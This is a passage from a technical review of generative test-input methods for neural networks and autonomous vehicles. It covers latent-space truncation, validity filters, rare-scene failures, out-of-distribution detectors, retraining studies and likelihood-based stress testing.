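*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses a region that matches the distribution better. The distance of a standard normal draw from the centre follows a chi distribution, so an inner and an outer radius can be set to enclose a given share of the draws. For 100 latent variables, radii of about 8.2 and 11.8 enclose the central 99%. This excludes the centre and the far corners, so the codes are typical of the distribution, but image quality still depends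 on the decoder.

### Truncating the latent code

Many GANs let users make images more typical by moving the latent code towards its average. With $w$ as the original code and $\bar w$ as the average, truncation replaces it with

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w).$$

At $\psi=1$, the code is unchanged. At $\psi=0.6$, it is only 60% as far from the average.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tests how truncation affects Mimicry, a test generator that uses StyleGAN2. Mimicry generates an image from a random latent code, called the seed, then mixes in features of another class and looks for the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's answer. It discards the mixed image if that differs too much from the original. For each setting, two assessors judged 25 of the cases and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The table gives how many of the 25 they judged valid,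 with the number of seeds used in brackets.

| Truncation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 (504) | 23 (431) | 13 (275) |
| $\psi=0.8$ | 16 (461) | 25 (718) | 16 (252) |
| $\psi=0.6$ | 20 (455) | 24 (392) | 17 (158) |
| $\psi=0.5$ | 17 (448) | 25 (526) | 16 (118) |
| Adaptive | 15 (161) | 22 (169) | 13 (255) |

On MNIST, 44% of images were valid without truncation (95% confidence interval about 24% to 65%) and 80% were valid at $\psi=0.6$ (about 59% to 93%). The 80% is also the best result from several settings, and the share didn't rise steadily with stronger truncation, since it was 64% at $\psi=0.8$ and 56% at 0.7. Truncation probably helps on MNIST, but the study is too small to establish 0.6 as the best value. Going from no truncation to $\psi=0.6$ added only four valid images on CIFAR-10 and one on FashionMNIST.

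Truncation also made the valid MNIST images more alike. Their average perceptual distance from one another fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi=0.6$. With the adaptive method, which lowers $\psi$ separately for each seed until the image is acceptable, the average distance was higher, at 0.252.

The fixed setting $\psi=0.6$ required less human labour per valid MNIST image than the adaptive method. People judged 25 cases for each setting, or 1.25 per valid image at $\psi=0.6$ and 1.67 with the adaptive method. The paper recommends the adaptive method for minimising human effort because it needed only about 11 seeds per valid image, compared with 23 at $\psi=0.6$. But people don't inspect the seeds, so using fewer of them saves computation rather than human labour.

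Duan and colleagues limit the distance from the seed image instead of the distance from the average. Their method, Latte, encodes the seed and moves its code towards that of an image from another class, in ten equal steps. Beyond the fifth step, the results increasingly resembled the other image, so the team set the limit at five steps. Latte then replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list and decodes the result. This keeps the parts familiar, but an unfamiliar combination of them could still produce a meaningless image.

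Latte's MNIST images differed less from their seeds than Sinvad's or Mimicry's, with average DINOv2 distances of 0.112, 0.135 and 0.159 respectively. However, nobody checked whether the images kept their labels. About 30% of Latte's 10,000 MNIST tests changed the prediction of a network that is 99% accurate on ordinary digits. Duan and colleagues do not call these changes definite errors, and some may be correct responses to images where the digit itself changed, such as an 8 that became a 9.

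The same caution applies to the later Sinvad paper, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, which reports that its VAE's images match human ideas of realism well. Sinvad's images can look realistic and still lose their original labels, as most of its valid SVHN images did. A conditional VAE, which also takes the class as input, might reduce this problem by letting the search hold the class fixed. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, by Speth, Jasper and colleagues, uses such a model, but fixing the class input doesn't guarantee that the decoded image belongs to that class.

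### Failures outside the decoder's range

A search over latent codes can only find failures on images that the decoder can produce. In the linear example, the decoder turns each code $z$ into the point $(z,0)$. Limiting $z$ to between −3 and 3 prevents the search from reaching $(10,0)$, which solves the earlier problem. But if the network under test fails at $(0,1)$, the search can't find that failure, because no $z$ decodes to that point.

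Image decoders have the same limitation. The main DFV decoder has two latent variables, so its images form at most a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. More variables allow more variety, but the decoder still can't set every pixel independently. It will usually smooth away camera noise, scratches and fine texture. A decoder trained on MNIST is also unlikely to produce a grey background. A classifier could fail on all of these kinds of images even if a long search of the latent space finds no failures.

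*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* calls latent searches "feature-only" for this reason. Its own method also searches for small changes to individual pixels, taking into account how natural the resulting image looks. This finds some failures that a decoder would miss, but it requires another measure of image quality, which can also have errors.

The 2024 study by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues gives some idea of how much a decoder can miss. They generated images with a recent type of VAE and measured the share of real test images that had a generated image closer than their fifth-nearest real image, using the features of a pre-trained network to compute distance. The share was 75% for MNIST, 57% for FashionMNIST, 77% for SVHN and 90% for aircraft runways, but only 27% for images from a driving simulator. A perfect generator would reach about 97% if the numbers of real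 and generated images were equal. Some of the gap may come from blur rather than missing content, but blur can also hide failures that depend on fine detail.

Missing failures are harder to notice with a latent search than with a filter, because a filter leaves rejected images that people can inspect, whereas the search never creates images outside its range. A tester can still check for some of this loss by taking real images that the network misclassifies, encoding and decoding them, and running the network on the reconstructions. If the network gets 70 of 100 reconstructions right, the decoder has removed whatever caused those 70 failures. Searching for the closest image that the decoder can produce would be a fairer test, because the encoder may not choose the best code. This search would also work for a GAN without an encoder.

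## Rare but real inputs, and ranking instead of discarding

Filters and latent searches both concentrate testing on inputs that resemble the training data. Part of the justification is that the network should rarely receive low-density inputs, so failures on them should hardly matter. But density is at best a guide to how often the network receives a kind of input, and the harm also depends on how often the network fails on it.

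### How rare scenes can cause most failures

Suppose that a network identifies obstacles in images from a car's camera. Common scenes make up 99.9% of the images, and the network fails on 0.01% of them. Rare scenes, such as an overturned lorry or a horse on the road, make up the other 0.1%, and the network fails on 20% of those. A million images then give these totals:

| Scenes | Images | Failure rate | Failures |
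|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 999,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Rare scenes cause two thirds of all failures. A filter that ranked every image correctly by rarity and cut the rarest 0.1% would hide all 200 of them. The remaining tests would suggest a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 3 in 10,000. Yet the filter would look excellent in calibration, because it wrongly rejects only one valid image in a thousand. (DAIV's rate for ordinary MNIST digits was three in a thousand.)

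Rare scenes that make up 0.1% of use cause most of the failures only if the network fails on them more than 999 times as often as on common ones. If it failed on 1% of rare scenes instead of 20%, they would cause 10 of 110 failures, and a filter that hid them would do little harm. But a tester can't find out which case applies using only tests that passed the filter.

Sampling images as they occur in use doesn't help much either. Ten thousand such images would include about ten rare scenes and produce about three failures in total. A thousand images of rare scenes would produce about 200 failures. The tester could then multiply this measured 20% failure rate by the rare scenes' share of use to get their contribution to the overall failure rate.

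The example also flatters the filter, since a plain image can have a very high density and almost never occur.

### Why the filter shares the network's gaps

If a kind of scene occurs once in 100,000 images, a training set of 50,000 would contain half an example on average, and there is a 61% chance that it would contain none. In that case, the network has no examples of the scene to learn from, and neither does a VAE learning to reconstruct the same images.

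Dola and colleagues read low density as a sign that the network had too few training examples nearby. If they are right, the same shortage that makes the filter reject an input also makes the network likely to get it wrong. Rejecting 1% of valid inputs at random would hide about 1% of the failures, but a filter that rejects inputs from gaps in the training data hides far more. In the example, rejecting 0.1% of the images hid 67% of the failures.

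Calibrating the filter on held-out images won't reveal the problem if those images come from the same collection as the training data and lack the same scenes. A better check is to gather real but unusual inputs from another source, such as incident reports, and count how many the filter rejects.

A tester could also train the filter on more data than the network was trained on. The cost of labelling limits the network's training set, but a VAE needs no labels, so it could learn from all the images the cameras have recorded. This would probably fill some of the gaps. It would also teach the VAE to reconstruct any corrupted frames in the recordings, so someone would have to look for those first.

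### Is a failure outside the distribution a fault?

Dola and colleagues would reject such failures as invalid, and Toledo and colleagues take a similar view. In *Cats are not fish* (2020), Berend, Xie and colleagues distinguish meaningful errors, which come from a defect in the model, from outliers that the model cannot handle because it lacks training data.

That distinction helps with diagnosis, but a developer still has to decide what to do. If people will drive the car past overturned lorries, a shortage of such images is itself a defect, and the developer should fix it by collecting more. Rejecting inputs is most justified when something outside the network guarantees the input distribution, such as a scanner that turns every background black.

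In *DistXplore*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue for keeping out-of-distribution tests that are still valid, because the training data are only a sample of the inputs a network may receive and real data drift away from that sample. They show recognisable examples from MNIST, SVHN and FashionMNIST that DAIV, the VAE filter of Dola and colleagues, treats as invalid. A few chosen examples are weak evidence, but DAIV also rejected many readable images in the 2022 human study.

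Rare failures are also worth keeping if the system may be attacked. An input's density describes how often it arises in ordinary use, but an attacker who has found one failing input can submit it every time. For example, a pattern of stickers might appear by chance on only one sign in a billion, but an attacker can put it on every sign in a street.

### A detector in front of the network

Dola and colleagues also outline a design they call a defensive network, which they leave for future work. A detector checks each input before the network runs. If the input is in distribution, the network processes it; otherwise, the system returns an error. This gives the network the separate validity check that an ordinary program has.

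With this design, tests of the network need only cover in-distribution inputs, while tests of the detector must cover a wider range. Dola and colleagues expect that higher coverage would then indicate a better test suite, as it does in ordinary software, because invalid inputs would exercise the detector and not the network.

The design also provides the clearest justification for a validity filter. If the product runs the same generative model with the same threshold, it would never answer a test input that the filter rejects, so the network's mistake on that input can't reach a user. If the product has no such detector, the network will answer and the mistake counts as a failure. A tester who discards failures with DAIV should therefore ask whether the product will contain DAIV too. The product must also respond safely when it rejects an input. A program that sorts photographs can pass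 a rejected one to a person, but a car at speed still has to act without the network's answer.

Even then, a detector can catch most unfamiliar inputs and still miss many failures. Suppose it catches 900 of the 1,000 rare scenes in the example. The network fails on about 20 of the 100 missed scenes if they are a random selection, but it could fail on all 100. The detection rate is 90% in both cases, and the detector stops none of the 100 failures on common scenes.

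*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes this objection to the way researchers evaluate such monitors. It proposes judging them by how many incorrect predictions they discard, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. In its experiments on popular datasets, very good detection of unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by how well they detected such data did not identify the best one for catching errors.

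The choice of tests also affects this judgement. Wang and colleagues ran a detector called Attack as Defense, which flags an input if a small attack easily changes its label. On the four networks where they could search a VAE's outputs, the detector caught between 97% and 100% of the resulting errors. It caught only 43% of the errors from their own tool, averaged over ten networks.

### Retraining on rare failures

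Developers often add failing tests to the training data and retrain the network. If out-of-distribution failures were worthless, retraining should help only when the added tests are in distribution.

Berend and colleagues studied 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They compared five methods for detecting out-of-distribution data and used the best one to sort inputs produced by eight kinds of alteration and six testing criteria. They then retrained networks on the sorted errors. Retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

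In the shorter 2021 study, Berend also retrained networks with only out-of-distribution errors added to the training data, and reported that accuracy on the 2,000 test errors fell by 54.62% on average. The baseline is unclear. If the 2,000 were chosen because the original network misclassified them, its accuracy on them was zero and could not fall, so the comparison is presumably with a network retrained on randomly chosen errors. The result is still a strong reason not to train on a test generator's unfiltered output. It doesn't show that valid but unusual images are harmful, because the detector, Outlier Exposure, may have grouped them with unreadable ones.

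Wang and colleagues built DistXplore to produce errors with varied distributions while keeping them valid. It starts with 100 images of one class and alters them, for example by rotating them or changing their brightness. A genetic algorithm keeps the sets of images whose outputs just before the network's final layer are statistically closest to those of another class. As the sets get closer to that class, Wang and colleagues collect images at a range of distances for retraining. In samples they checked by hand, 95% to 99% of the errors were valid, depending on the dataset.

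They then tested the retrained networks on 9,000 errors from each of four families of tools. The table gives one SVHN network's accuracy after retraining with different tools.

| Source of the added errors | On DistXplore's errors | On adversarial attacks | On coverage-guided errors | On distribution-aware errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 60% | 54% | 48% | 87% |
| DeepHunter (coverage-guided) | 26% | 59% | 29% | 78% |
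| BIM (an adversarial attack) | 5% | 79% | 14% | 71% |
| Search over a VAE's outputs | 4% | 49% | 12% | 70% |

A quarter of the test errors came from DistXplore, which gives it an unfair advantage. It still leads here without that quarter, averaging 63%, compared with 55% for DeepHunter and 44% for the VAE search. The paper's overall accuracies are harder to interpret. For the same network design on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 83% overall, but the accuracies on the four equal parts average 64%.

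The VAE search did badly partly because of how it changes images. DistXplore and DeepHunter rotate and shift them, whereas the VAE search and the attacks mostly make changes that resemble noise. A network that has seen no additional rotated images will tend to fail on them regardless of how the tool treats density. The experiment therefore supports adding varied images to the training data more clearly than it supports adding out-of-distribution ones.

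None of these four test sets consists of images from real use. A study by Hu, Guo and colleagues on selecting tests for retraining comes closer, since it includes distribution shift "in the wild" as well as simulated shift. They found that no existing selection method was best under every data distribution. Their own method, which takes the distribution into account, improved accuracy by up to 30.09% more than the others under real shift. Retraining on the selected tests together with the original training data worked better than using the selected tests alone.

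### Looking for rare inputs deliberately

Dola's later work uses the generative model to find inputs that are both valid and rare. Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), the measure from the 2023 thesis that filters tests before counting them, increases when tests cover unusual combinations of features. If each latent variable is divided into 20 intervals, three variables have $20^3=8{,}000$ combinations. Ten variables contain 120 sets of three, giving 960,000 combinations before those outside the chosen part of the distribution are excluded. Ten thousand near-copies of one upright 7 would cover very few of these combinations.

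To check that IDC responds to the variety of tests and not their number, Dola compared the effect of adding a few inputs with new features to a test set with the effect of adding many inputs without new features. The thesis reports that IDC was more sensitive to feature diversity than the older coverage measures were.

CIT4DNN, the tool in the 2024 study by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, generates tests to fill these combinations. It works in four steps:

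1. The program divides each latent variable into intervals.
2. It builds a list of codes in which every feasible combination of intervals, for any chosen number of variables, occurs at least once.
3. It moves any code that lies outside a chosen shell of the latent space onto that shell.
4. It decodes the codes into images.

An example in the thesis has two latent variables, each divided at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 into four intervals of about equal probability. The shell lies between the circles that enclose 97% and 99% of the distribution, with radii of about 2.65 and 3.03. A random draw lands in the shell only 2% of the time, but CIT4DNN can put every test there. The 2024 paper reports that the tool is more effective than existing methods at targeting rare inputs that reveal faults. According to the thesis, the tool's tests reach 100% on the coverage measure.

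With many latent variables, CIT4DNN can miss an image that is extremely unusual in one respect, as a horse on the road might be, because it selects codes by their total distance from the centre. For 100 variables, the same shell runs from about 11.3 to 11.7, while an ordinary draw lies about 10 from the centre. A code with one variable at 4 and the rest at typical values has a distance of about $\sqrt{99+16}=10.7$, which is too close to the centre to fall in the shell, even though a given variable is that extreme only about six times in 100,000.

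*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN does not target a model's weaknesses, and that rare inputs may not expose them. The criticism is fair if the goal is to find as many failures as possible. But choosing inputs without looking at the network lets testers measure how often the network fails on rare inputs, which they can't do with a search for failures. Both approaches can test only inputs that the decoder can produce.

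### Ranking failures by likelihood

A tester can keep every failure and put the most likely ones first, instead of rejecting those whose likelihood is below some threshold. Engineers who test control systems have worked this way for years. Their test is usually a sequence of events, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and a probability model describes how likely each event is.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The method looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure:

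$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances. Its reward for each one is the log-likelihood of that disturbance, and it receives a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian has to drift four units sideways to be hit, and each step's sideways movement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. One lurch of 4 lowers the log-likelihood by 8 compared with no movement, while four steps of 1 in the same direction lower it by only 2. The search will therefore favor a gradual drift, which is also the more believable way for the accident to happen.

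Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method found more near mid-air collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. In some of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds before the pilots responded to the advice.

Ranking keeps the evidence that a filter would discard. Developers can stop reading when their time runs out, return to the list later, or reorder it when the conditions of use change. But failures low on the list still go unseen if nobody reads that far. In the example of the rare scenes, the 100 common failures would come first, and developers who stopped there would miss the other 200.

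Grouping the failures by kind before ranking them would help. Each image of an overturned lorry may have a tiny density, while such images together cause more failures than any common scene. Ranking the kinds by total frequency would put the lorries near the top.

Another option is to sample failures in proportion to their probability instead of looking for the single likeliest one. The target is the distribution of runs $\tau$ that end in failure,

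$$p(\tau\mid\text{failure})\propto p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau\in E],$$

where the indicator is 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. In the example, two thirds of such samples would be rare scenes. Delecki and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a diffusion model in rounds to produce runs that come closer and closer to failure. They report that it needs fewer simulations and finds more of the different kinds of failure than earlier methods.

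### Learned models of traffic

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each disturbance. A formula may be enough for sensor noise, but the movements of several cars at a junction depend on one another, so researchers learn their joint probability from recordings. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe et al., 2022) presents STRIVE, which uses a conditional VAE trained to model how vehicles move together. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and changes the latent variables until another vehicle collides with the car under test, while the VAE keeps the movements plausible.

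STRIVE then runs a second search for a path that the car could have taken to avoid the collision. If there is none, the scenario is of little use for improving the car's planning software. The tool also groups the scenarios by type of collision. However, the VAE has the same weakness as an image filter. If the recordings contain no driver going the wrong way down a motorway, it will treat such a driver as implausible, however often this happens on real roads.

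### Likelihoods of runs with different lengths

Log-likelihoods can't rank a failure after 20 steps against one after 40, because every step adds a term. If each disturbance is a movement with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a step with no disturbance adds 1.4 to the log-likelihood when movement is measured in metres and subtracts 3.2 when it is measured in centimetres. Twenty extra steps like this would raise the score by 28 in metres and lower it by 64 in centimetres, so the choice of unit could change which failure ranks higher.

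Subtracting the highest possible log-density at each step removes this effect, so an undisturbed step no longer changes a run's score. But ordinary noise still lowers the score by an average of half a nat per step for each disturbed variable, so longer runs would still rank lower just for being longer. A tester can compare runs of equal length with some confidence. For runs of different lengths, it is safer to estimate the probability of each kind of failure within a fixed period, such as one minute of driving, by counting how often it occurs in weighted simulations.

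### The likeliest failure may not be the worst

Corso and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tended to return accidents the car could not have avoided, often of the same type. A pedestrian stepping out directly in front of the car may be the most likely way for a collision to happen, but it gives the developer nothing to fix. After the researchers added knowledge of the driving task to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

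Ranking by likelihood also ignores harm. Suppose a car scrapes a kerb on 100 trips in a million and hits a cyclist on one, and the collision does 1,000 times as much damage as a scrape. The scrape ranks first by likelihood, but the collision accounts for ten times as much expected harm. To rank by expected harm, a tester has to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by an estimate of the harm it does. A generative model trained on ordinary inputs can't supply that estimate, so people have to.
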